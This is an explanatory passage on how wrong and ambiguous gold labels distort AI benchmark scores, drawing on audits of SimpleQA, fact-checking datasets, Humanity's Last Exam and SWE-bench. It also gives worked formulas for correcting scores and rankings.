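The two teams checked different sets of questions, so the 12% doesn't mean that OpenAI's 3% was too low by a factor of four. When several questions shared a source page, Haas and colleagues preferred one that three leading models had all answered incorrectly, and they also favored hard questions in later steps. This raises the share of wrong labels, because a model that correctly answers a question with a wrong gold label is marked as incorrect.

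Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have bad labels, and all three models are marked wrong on 90% of those but on only 40% of the other 970. Keeping only the questions that all three models got marked wrong on leaves 27 questions with bad labels and 388 with good ones. This filtering more than doubles the share of bad labels, from 3% to 6.5%.

SimpleQA already had some of this problem. OpenAI's trainers could keep a question only if at least one of four model responses was wrong, and they judged the responses themselves. A trainer with a mistaken answer would mark correct responses wrong and keep the question.

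The preference for hard questions can't explain the whole difference. If OpenAI's 2.8% applied to all 4,326 questions, about 121 would be bad. Haas and colleagues removed 145 from a set little more than a quarter as large, after earlier steps had already dropped many questions for unrelated reasons. They must also have used a stricter standard. A third trainer's answer counts as a match if the trainer finds one page with the gold answer, even if another page disagrees, whereas Haas and colleagues looked for pages that disagreed. Their search models may also have introduced some false conflicts by misreading pages.

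The 12% is the share of questions removed, so it isn't an estimate of how many gold answers were wrong. Some of the removed questions had a defensible answer, and the team corrected some wrong answers and kept those questions.

### How the cleaning changed one model's score

Haas and colleagues report the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each step. The score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions that it answered correctly.

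| Stage | Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before checking for conflicting sources | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| After removing ambiguous and conflicting questions without numerical answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| After removing numerical questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| After accepting a range of values for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| After dropping 73 easy questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

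The score rose by 4.4 points before the last step, although the model hadn't changed. Almost half of the increase came from accepting a range of values, which didn't remove any questions. For example, the gold answer for the longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738, and the new rule accepts anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022. Rejecting an answer slightly outside the old limits was a grading problem rather than a wrong label, but it lowered the model's score in the same way.

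The score finally fell to 55.6 because the team deliberately dropped questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, to keep the benchmark difficult. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1 on the original SimpleQA, so someone comparing only the first and last scores would conclude that the cleaning had made almost no difference.

If we treat the score in the table as plain accuracy, the model matched the gold answer on roughly 31% of the first 101 questions the team removed, compared with 56% of those that remained. Removing the doubtful questions therefore took away some credit as well as some unfair penalties.

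Google's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came first on the benchmark Google cleaned. It also led on the original version, so the cleaning didn't create its lead. But the team did its own checking, and an outside check of the removed questions would make the result easier to trust.

### Fact-checking benchmarks that supply the evidence

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) audited 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. Each item has a statement, a document, and a label for whether the document supports the statement. Labeling doesn't require a web search, so the results show how often people misread evidence, not how often they fail to find it.

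The team first had a model discard statements that can't be checked without more context, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where "this" is undefined. That removed about 42% of the original examples. The error rates below apply only to the remaining examples, so they probably understate how many unclear items the 14 benchmarks contain.

Four large models then judged every remaining item. At least one contradicted the human label on about 40% of the items, or roughly 700, which was still too many to check by hand. The team used further model-based judges to assess whether the reasoning behind each verdict was complete, consistent and sound. Only 344 items passed all these tests. Two of the paper's authors then examined each one, taking about four minutes per item:

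| Finding | Items | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original label was wrong | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| The item was ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| The model was wrong | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

When a model's answer contradicted the label and its reasoning passed these tests, the label was clearly right only a fifth of the time. That makes the method an efficient way to find problems, but the auditors were judging the model's reasoning rather than starting from the document alone. A well-written argument may have persuaded them to accept some corrections they wouldn't have made on their own.

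The other 1,405 items kept their original labels without anyone rereading them. They include about 350 where a model's output had contradicted the label but its reasoning didn't pass. If even 4% of the 1,405 labels are wrong, that adds 56 errors and brings the true error rate close to 10%.

Most of the 117 corrections changed a label from "not supported" to "supported", because the original annotators had missed support in the document they were given. Annotators who also have to search for their evidence would miss more.

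#### What made items ambiguous

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous items by their main cause:

- **Context (37.7%):** the document leaves something out or only hints at it. For example, the statement gives a person's full name but the document doesn't.
- **Language (29.6%):** a word or sentence has more than one reasonable meaning.
- **Knowledge (20.1%):** the answer depends on a fact that isn't in the document, such as that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United.
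- **Numbers (10.1%):** the answer depends on rounding, as when the document gives 1,000.3 and the statement gives 1,000.

The remaining 2.5% had other causes. A written rule on rounding or common knowledge could settle many of these items.

The auditors' initial agreement was only 52.4%, so they reviewed 171 items where some of the disagreement might have come from mistakes. They labeled an item "ambiguous" if either auditor still saw a debatable point or if they couldn't agree. A different pair of auditors would probably have divided the 276 problem items differently between "wrong" and "ambiguous", so the total is more reliable than the count for either group.

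The problems also varied by dataset, so a single average error rate for fact-checking benchmarks would hide the differences. Only one of 90 items from SciFact, the dataset that *Fact or Fiction* introduced, was ambiguous, compared with 14 of 100 from ExpertQA, whose labels come from specialists. This may partly explain why DeepFact's own verifier matched only 55% of ExpertQA's labels.

#### A model that fell from second to fifth

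The team put the corrected and undisputed items in a set called ClearFacts and the ambiguous ones in another called GrayFacts. They then compared nine systems, leaving out the four models that had helped to find the errors. These are the macro-F1 scores of the five that ranked highest at first, with their ranks in brackets:

| System | Before the audit | ClearFacts | GrayFacts, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
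| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck is a small model trained specifically to check statements against documents. It scored 0.7 points above OpenAI's o1 before the audit and 4.2 points below it afterward. Much of its initial lead came from the ambiguous items, where it matched the original labels more often than the larger models did. Seo and colleagues conclude that wrong and ambiguous labels can seriously distort a ranking.

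The audit may have exaggerated the fall, though. An item could enter GrayFacts only if at least one of four large models had contradicted its label. Other large models tend to give similar answers, so they were almost certain to do badly on this set. o1 scored 9.4, far below what random guessing would have scored. Removing these items was therefore bound to help systems that resemble the four models, and MiniCheck resembles them least. Leaving the four models out of the ranking doesn't solve this, because other large models still benefit.

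This objection applies less to the corrected labels, because two people agreed on each correction. But a fairer test would have also used MiniCheck to select items for review. If that had uncovered other wrong labels, MiniCheck's score would have risen too.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 very difficult questions in mathematics, science and the humanities. Academics and other specialists wrote them for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Most of the answers come from the writers' own expertise, not from annotators searching the web. But several teams have audited the benchmark, and their results show how much an error rate depends on what auditors count as an error.

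The way the organisers collected questions made wrong answers likely. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* says that people competed for a share of USD 500,000 and that a question reached human reviewers only if several leading models failed it. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this test. A question with a wrong answer key would nearly always pass, because a model that solved it correctly would be marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong answer keys and 95% of those passed, they would make up 3,325 of the 13,000, or about 26%.

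The reviewers had graduate degrees, but Phan and colleagues didn't expect them to verify a whole solution if it would take more than five minutes. Few people can check a research-level answer in that time, so most of the wrong answers that got past the models could also get past the reviewers.

#### Checking chemistry and biology against published papers

In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI tools to check the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against the published literature. It found that about 29% were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

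Phan and colleagues, who made the benchmark, responded by estimating that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure for those three subjects would have been 25% with only one reviewer per question.

Both the 18% and 29% estimates could be right, because the two teams measured different things. FutureHouse counted misleading answers as well as incorrect ones, and it asked whether published papers supported each answer. Phan and colleagues measured whether experts disagreed. An answer that rests on a contested finding could fail the first test and pass the second. The 25% figure also shows how much the estimate depends on the number of reviewers, since a lone reviewer's mistakes look like errors in the benchmark.

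Even if the lower figure is right and experts dispute nearly a fifth of the answers in these subjects, a difference of a few points between two models may reflect the disputed questions more than the models' knowledge of biology.

A check against published papers can miss evidence, and the writer of a question at the edge of a field may know something that nobody has published. Finding no paper that supports an answer is therefore weaker grounds for rejecting it than finding papers that contradict it, and an audit should report the two cases separately.

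#### HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the written solution. Models attempted every question eight times, and the team treated a mismatch with the reference answer as a warning sign. Internal experts then decided which questions to accept. When a question needed repair, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, and internal experts chose the final version.

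| Outcome | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 27% figure doesn't measure how many of the benchmark's answers were right, because the team kept a question unchanged only if there was positive evidence that it was sound. Many revisions fixed the written solution, which doesn't affect scores, or the formatting of a formula. The uncertain group includes questions from subjects where the team couldn't reliably check answers. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science.

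The scores give a better idea of how many questions had a problem that mattered. The last two columns cover only questions where the team changed the wording or the answer, and all the results leave out questions with images:

| Model | Original, all questions | Revised, all questions | Original, changed questions | Revised, changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
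| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the overall gain as 7–10 points, though DeepSeek gained 11.5. For most models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, as we would expect if the team had changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the questions and left the rest as they were.

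The revision broke a tie but otherwise left the order of the models unchanged, and the same model came first in both versions. The gaps between the models changed more. DeepSeek was 5.1 points behind Qwen before the revision and 1.8 points behind afterwards.

#### Whether the revisions are right

Surprisingly, every model scored higher on the changed questions than on the revised benchmark as a whole. Grok, for example, scored 43% on the changed questions and 29% overall.

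One explanation is that these questions were never very hard. They got into the benchmark because their answer labels were wrong, which made models appear to fail, and even a weaker model can solve many of them once somebody corrects the labels. This fits how the organisers collected questions.

The other is that some revisions moved the answers towards what models tend to say. Models helped to flag the questions, proposed some of the repairs and checked the results. Zhai and colleagues treated the models' output only as supporting evidence and left the final decision to experts. But an expert who is unsure about a difficult question may accept an answer that several models agree on, and if the models share a mistake, the revised benchmark then counts that mistake as correct.

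Both explanations could be partly true, and the scores can't show how much each contributes. A useful test would be to give new experts a random sample of the changed questions, without the old answer, the new answer or any model's work, and see which answer they reach.

HLE-Verified also comes from a model developer. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Alibaba competes on the benchmark, so it has an interest in how the answers change. There is no clear sign that the revisions favoured Qwen, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points and four of the other six models gained more. Alibaba has published the revised questions with a record of the corrections, so others can check them.

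The models' stated confidence may also offer an easy way to decide which disputes to examine first. On the changed questions, the gap between GPT-5.2's confidence and its accuracy fell from 63 to 28 after the revision, on the benchmark's calibration measure, where 0 is ideal. Before the revision, the model had often been confident in answers that the benchmark marked wrong. Auditors should look early at questions where several models confidently give the same "wrong" answer.

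### Errors of fact and errors of reasoning

An overall error rate for Humanity's Last Exam combines two kinds of error in the benchmark's answers. An auditor can find factual errors by looking up the facts, but has to work through the problem to find errors in reasoning.

HLE-Verified has examples of errors that an auditor can confirm with a textbook and errors that an auditor can confirm by calculation. One medical question asked which part of the brain was damaged in a patient with a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original answer was the reticular formation, but by standard anatomy it should be the midbrain, which contains that nerve's nucleus. In a mathematics question, the original formula gave the wrong result even for small cases that a person could count directly, so an auditor can show that it's wrong without finding a web page that mentions it.

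Physics questions have many errors of the second kind. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, which tests whether models can spot faulty reasoning, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) chose text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that required several steps of reasoning. Of the 99 they reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. With a sample of that size, the true rate for such questions could be anywhere from about 10% to 25%.

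They also found questions with more than one defensible answer. One question, about metal fatigue, required the solver to assume a maximum number of loading cycles. The reference answer used 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard. A model that used 1 million would be marked wrong even if its reasoning was correct.

Auditors can also make an ambiguous question look settled without resolving the ambiguity. One computer science question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked what percentage of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 100%, because hardware introduces tiny numerical differences. HLE-Verified changed the answer to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who had measured the rate on a real machine could reasonably defend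 the original. Adding "in theory" to the question would have removed the ambiguity.

Factual errors are more relevant to someone building a benchmark from web searches, because a high error rate in physics derivations is little help in estimating how often annotators copy a wrong date. FutureHouse's check is the closest comparison among these audits, but it covered difficult scientific questions, on which sources conflict more often than they do on most everyday claims.

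### New versions of the same benchmark

Humanity's Last Exam has kept changing. Before settling on the final 2,500 questions in April 2025, its team paid outsiders to report errors and removed the questions with confirmed errors. The team also removed questions that were too easy to look up. To find these, it collected questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool and incorrectly without one, then checked by hand whether the answer was easy to find.

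Removing questions whose reference answers a model can find on the web makes sense for a test of expert knowledge. But finding a reference answer there is also some evidence that it is right, so removing these questions leaves a larger share whose answers nobody can easily confirm.

The makers now maintain HLE-Rolling, a version they update with corrections from outside experts. Scale Labs describes it as a replacement to use once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", where faulty questions keep scores from rising much further. The September 2026 update also swapped some easy questions for harder ones from a private set. The corrections can therefore raise a model's score while the harder questions lower it, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA Verified. Publishing a score after each change would show the effect of each.

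Another version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, 272 of which include an image. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes it as "refined and updated", and the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives it a 10% weight in its overall ranking of models. That description doesn't include how many labels are still wrong. To estimate that number, somebody would have to recheck a random sample and publish the result.

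HLE-Diamond has 500 questions that test knowledge and 500 that test reasoning. Auditors could look up the answers to the knowledge questions, work through the reasoning questions, and report an error rate for each type, which would make the audit more informative.

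## Calculating what label errors do to a model's score

If 3% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, the effect on a model's score depends on how the model answers the mislabelled questions. It loses a point for each one it answers correctly and gains a point for each wrong answer that matches the wrong label, so the error rate alone isn't enough to correct the score.

### From true accuracy to observed score

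Let t be the model's true accuracy, s the chance that the benchmark marks a right answer as correct, and a the chance that it marks a wrong answer as correct. The observed score r is then:

r = s × t + a × (1 − t)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, s is 0.97 and a is 0.01:

r = 0.97 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.873 + 0.001 = 0.874

The model scores 87.4%, which is 2.6 points too low.

The value of a depends partly on how many answers are possible. If every claim is either true or false, any wrong answer to a mislabelled claim matches its label, so 3% wrong labels make a about 0.03. With short written answers, a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label by accident, and a is close to zero unless the model and the annotator made the same mistake.

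*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to human reviewers who sometimes misjudge a model's answers. The formula comes from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can push a score in either direction. The observed score is too high when t is below a / (a + 1 − s) and too low when t is above it. In the example, that threshold is 25%, so any reasonably good model's score is too low. But if a language model marks the answers, rejecting 10% of the right ones and accepting 30% of the wrong ones, the score is too high for every model whose true accuracy is below 75%.

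Even a perfect model can score only s, or 97% here. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that no model's expected score can be higher than a perfect model's if the chance of each wrong label depends only on an item's true label, and the true label is always the most likely one. Comparing a model's score with s is therefore a quick way to check whether label errors are holding it down. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker has finished talking, estimates that 97.1% of its labels are right. Its best model scores 86.1%, so most of the mistakes counted against the model are its own rather than label errors. The 97.1% estimate is rough because it comes from one person listening to 197 clips.

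A score above the ceiling is a warning sign. If 3% of labels are wrong and a model scores 99%, it must have matched at least two-thirds of the wrong labels. It may have learned from the annotators' sources, or seen the benchmark's answers in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a similar case on a programming benchmark, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included details from the software's release notes.

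### From observed score to true accuracy

Rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy:

t = (r − a) / (s − a) = (0.874 − 0.01) / (0.97 − 0.01) = 0.90

In practice, s and a are estimates. To get them, someone has to check a sample of the model's answers carefully and see how the benchmark marked them. If the benchmark scored n answers, and the checked sample contains m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones, the variance of the corrected score is approximately:

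[r(1 − r)/n + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × a(1 − a)/m₀] / (s − a)²

The first term reflects the limited number of questions, and the other two reflect uncertainty about s and a. For the model above, with 1,000 scored answers:

| How well s and a are known | Corrected score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Exactly | 90% ± 2.1 points |
| From 200 right and 100 wrong answers | 90% ± 3.1 points |
| From 50 right and 100 wrong answers | 90% ± 4.9 points |

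Adding questions to the benchmark doesn't remove this uncertainty. With the sample in the second row, the interval would still be ±2.2 points even if the benchmark had unlimited questions.

Nearly all the extra uncertainty in this example comes from s, because the model has many more right answers than wrong ones. Checking more right answers would therefore help most, but for a weak model it may be better to check more wrong ones. Lee and colleagues suggest checking about ten of each first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining checks.

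The formula also divides by s − a, so corrections are unreliable when the marking barely separates right from wrong answers. If s − a is 0.1, an error of one point in the observed score becomes an error of ten points in the corrected score.

### Comparing two models

If s and a are the same for models A and B, subtracting one score from the other gives:

observed gap = (s − a) × true gap

When s − a is 0.96, a true gap of 5 points between two models appears as 4.8 points, and the better model still ranks first.

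A gap of less than 3 points between two models can therefore be meaningful even when 3% of the labels are wrong. Both models are scored against the same wrong labels, so much of the effect cancels out. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of whether models can predict how fast a program runs, found that treating label errors as independent for each model made the uncertainty in the gap 1.8 to 3 times too large.

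The reassuring result depends on s and a being the same for both models, which fails if one model shares the annotators' mistakes and the other doesn't. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and annotators copied wrong answers to 30 of them from the same popular website. Model A learned the website's answers, while model B searches more widely and finds the right ones:

| | Model A | Model B |
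|---|---|---|
| Right answers to the 970 correctly labelled questions | 900 | 885 |
| Right answers to the 30 mislabelled questions | 0 | 30 |
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 91.5% |
| Answers matching the gold label | 930 | 885 |
| Observed score | 93.0% | 88.5% |

B is better by 1.5 points but appears to be worse by 4.5. On each mislabelled question, A's wrong answer is marked right and B's right answer is marked wrong, so wrong labels on 3% of the questions can move the gap by as much as 6 points. If the observed gap were more than 6 points, these errors couldn't have reversed the order.

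Correcting both scores with the same s and a doesn't help. With s = 0.97 and a = 0.01, A's corrected score is 95.8% and B's is 91.1%, so A's false lead grows slightly. For A, s is actually 1 and a is 0.30, because the benchmark credits 30 of A's 100 wrong answers. For B, s is actually 0.967 and a is 0.

The example is extreme, since a real model would probably share only some of the annotators' mistakes. But models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement between models even when both were wrong, especially between accurate ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Neither study compared models' mistakes with annotators', so this is indirect evidence. If every model shares an annotator's mistake, all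 their scores rise together and their ranking stays the same. The ranking is most likely to change when a new model searches better than the older ones and no longer makes the mistake.

Models can also differ in s and a because they answer in different ways. If annotators often miss evidence, many of the wrong labels will be "not enough information", and a model that stops searching early will match more of them than one that keeps searching. *RePOPE* (2025), an audit of a benchmark about objects in images, found that label errors were unevenly distributed and that correcting them moved some of the highest-ranked models to the bottom.

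*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions whose correct answers were known. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but when another language model marked the answers, Gemma appeared to be 12.7 points worse. Correcting both scores with shared error rates made it appear 33 points worse. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong winner. The marking was very poor, with s − a estimated at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Most human labels should be much better, so their errors would distort the comparison in the same way but by less.

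One way to test a ranking of models is to gradually increase the share of mislabelled items in the test set and note when the order changes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) did this using items known to be mislabelled. It estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets. If the order changes at an error rate close to the benchmark's own, the ranking is unreliable.

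### Why label errors matter most near the top

As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, but the wrong labels remain. Suppose 3% of labels are wrong and a model is right 95% of the time, whether or not the label is. Out of 10,000 answers, the benchmark marks 785 as wrong:

- 485 are wrong answers to correctly labelled questions.
- 285 are right answers to mislabelled questions.
- 15 are wrong answers to mislabelled questions, assuming they don't match the wrong label.

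The benchmark marked the last two groups, 300 answers in total, against a bad label. They make up 38% of the apparent failures. The share rises quickly with accuracy:

| True accuracy | Observed score | Share of apparent failures marked against a bad label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.5% | 6% |
| 80% | 77.6% | 13% |
| 90% | 87.3% | 24% |
| 95% | 92.2% | 38% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 76% |

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which uses software tests in place of gold labels, shows how high the share can get. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the reviewed tasks had serious faults in the tests or the task description. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that about 5–10% of all the tasks were invalid. Part of the difference arises because OpenAI reviewed only tasks that o3 often failed.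 But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so OpenAI must also have found faults that Epoch AI missed or didn't count.

The share can also be low. In a test of models that sort messages into categories, *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) compared the gold labels with those from an independent model. The two sets of labels differed on 3.5% of items, and those items accounted for 11% of the tested model's mistakes. In the other 89% of mistakes, the tested model was wrong by both sets of labels.

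#### Reading a model's mistakes

Developers often read a model's failures to decide what to fix. If the model is 95% accurate and 3% of labels are wrong, about 38 of every 100 apparent failures involve a wrong label, and the developer may train the model to copy the annotators' errors. Developers should therefore check the labels with a fresh search before looking for patterns in the failures. They should also check some of the apparent successes, which may include mistakes that the model shares with the annotators.

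#### Choosing hard questions

As with SimpleQA, keeping only the questions that strong models fail raises the share of wrong labels. *MMGist* (2026) calls questions "pseudo-hard" if they look difficult only because of a wrong label, ambiguity or faulty scoring.

The problem gets much worse as models improve. Suppose two models are each 95% accurate, and the builder keeps only the questions that both appear to fail. If their mistakes are independent, both will fail only about 24 of the 9,700 correctly labelled questions. They will also appear to fail all 300 mislabelled ones, assuming no wrong answer matches a wrong label. About 93% of the "hard" questions will therefore have wrong labels. In practice, models' mistakes overlap more than this. If the second model fails half of the questions that the first one fails, the share is about 55%, which is still far too high. The builder needs to check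 the labels after choosing the hard questions, even if an earlier check of the whole set found few errors.

Moving to a harder benchmark doesn't avoid the problem. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro. It later reviewed SWE-bench Pro too, found that roughly 30% of its tasks were flawed, and withdrew its recommendation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

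#### Deciding that a benchmark is exhausted

Researchers often retire a benchmark when scores level off at 90–95%, because they assume the remaining failures are bad labels. To test this assumption, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took samples from 15 such benchmarks and read every sampled question that at least one of several leading models got wrong.

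For most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures came from faulty labels or questions. But on most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model got everything right. For example, when asked which of two events happened second, several models gave the first event more than 85% of the time. These models were from January 2025, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes. The finding still shows that a high score on a faulty benchmark can hide a consistent weakness.

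Small differences in score near the ceiling can also matter a lot. In the table above, the model that scores 92.2% has a true error rate of 5% and the one that scores 96.0% has a true error rate of 1%, so the first makes five times as many mistakes.

A benchmark may stop separating the best models before they have mastered the task. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) corrected a test in which models choose the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. Three lexicographers independently reviewed suspicious items, and the team changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. The best model scored 95.6%. The three leading families of models were statistically tied, so the benchmark can no longer rank them, though it can still show where they fail. On the hardest items, the models still did slightly worse than the lexicographers, who themselves agreed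 only moderately (a kappa of 0.537).

### Scoring ambiguous items separately

The formula assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. Whether an answer to an ambiguous item is right depends on which reading or rule the scorer adopts, so there is no single true accuracy to recover. Correcting for such items as if they were label errors would hide the scorer's choice, which readers ought to see.

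*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that items with no stable best answer can still be useful for training, where errors average out over many examples. It says they are poor benchmark items, however, because each label is treated as the truth when models are ranked. A benchmark builder who keeps these items can at least score them separately.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 items are clear and a model gets 874 of those right, or 92.0%. Each of the other 50 has two defensible labels. The model gives the gold label on 20 of them, the other defensible label on 25, and an answer that nobody could defend on five. Its score then depends on how the benchmark treats the 50:

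| Treatment of the 50 ambiguous items | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 92.0% |
| Accept only the gold label | 89.4% |
| Accept only the other defensible label | 89.9% |
| Accept either label | 91.9% |

Many ambiguities depend on one rule that affects a whole group of items. For example, FEVER and AVERITEC have different rules for claims like "Shakira is Canadian". To see whether the choice of rule affects the ranking, a builder can score every model twice, once with "not enough information" as the answer to such claims and once with "refuted". If the ranking changes, both results belong in the report.

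Another option is to merge labels that experts can't reliably separate. When Philippov and colleagues grouped closely related meanings, both the lexicographers' agreement and the models' accuracy rose with all four groupings they tried. They also published each lexicographer's choices, so others can score models against the full distribution of labels (the soft labels discussed earlier).

People can also judge the model's answer directly instead of comparing it with a gold label. Ding and colleagues did this for programs that link names in a text to Wikipedia pages. Workers could accept, change or remove each link. They often accepted the programs' links at a higher rate than the gold links, although the programs had scored poorly when their links had to match the gold labels exactly. If workers were too willing to accept links, that should have helped the gold links just as much. With this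 method, a model gets credit for a defensible answer that the annotators didn't think of, but someone has to judge every new model's answers.

### Correcting a large set with a small checked sample

A builder can correct a model's score without rechecking the whole benchmark. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways to combine many cheap, imperfect judgements with a few careful ones. One is to estimate s and a from the careful judgements and use the formula above. The other is prediction-powered inference, which measures the average mistake in the sample and adds it to the overall score:

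corrected score = score on the full set + (checked score on the sample − original score on the sample)

Suppose a model scores 87.4% on 10,000 claims, and experts recheck a random 400. They find ten right answers that the benchmark had marked wrong, and no wrong answers that it had marked correct. The model's score on the sample therefore rises by 10 / 400, or 2.5 points, and its corrected score on the full set is 89.9%.

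The correction is fairly precise because the old and new labels agree on most claims. The next table gives approximate 95% intervals for a model with the values of t, s and a used at the start:

| Claims rechecked | Using only the rechecked claims | Combining them with all 10,000 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.9 points | ±3.3 points |
| 200 | ±4.2 points | ±2.4 points |
| 400 | ±2.9 points | ±1.7 points |
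| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | ±1.2 points |

For this model, rechecking 400 claims and using the original scores gives better precision than rechecking 1,000 and ignoring them.

#### When the cheap judgements don't help

Choi and colleagues tested whether using a language model's judgements reduces the number of human judgements needed. They had eight models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. With the method they used, only 6 of the 56 pairs of judge and judged model needed fewer human judgements than checking a random sample of answers directly. On a second test, which included images, none of the pairs did.

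A judge can be accurate overall and still be of little use. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have required about four times as many human checks as not using it. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted everything would have been almost as accurate. Gold labels with a 3% error rate are far more useful. With s at 0.97, a at 0.01 and a model that is 90% accurate, Choi and colleagues' formula implies the corrected score needs about a third as many human checks as direct sampling. This assumes the benchmark is very large and the builder can choose the best mix of right and wrong answers to check.

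The study also tested using the model's stated confidence to choose which answers to check. Checking each confidence level in proportion to the number of answers it contained gave a typical error of 2.5 points with 200 checks. A simple random sample would have needed about 250 checks to do as well. Checking the same number of answers at every level raised the typical error to 4.6 points, because GPT-5.5 rarely reported low confidence and most of the checks went to small groups.

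#### Random samples and separate corrections

Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased if the model's accuracy differs between the sample and the full benchmark, as it would if the builder rechecked only the claims that models disputed. Their own method, based on s and a, still works then, provided s and a are the same in the sample as elsewhere. Disputed claims would probably fail that condition because more of their labels are wrong, so a random sample is safer for both methods.

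Fiedler's results show the danger of using one model's s and a to correct another's score. In that study, people would have to check each model's answers separately, which is expensive. A benchmark with fixed gold labels doesn't need separate checks because each label belongs to a claim rather than to a model's answer. Once someone has rechecked a claim, a program can rescore every model on it and give each model its own correction.

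In the earlier example with models A and B, randomly rechecking 400 of the 1,000 questions would find about 12 of the 30 wrong labels. A's estimated score would fall by about 3 points and B's would rise by about 3, which puts B ahead by 1.5 points, with an interval of roughly ±2.6. That would be enough to withdraw the claim that A leads by 4.5 points, but not to conclude that B is better. Showing that B is ahead would require rechecking about 670 questions.

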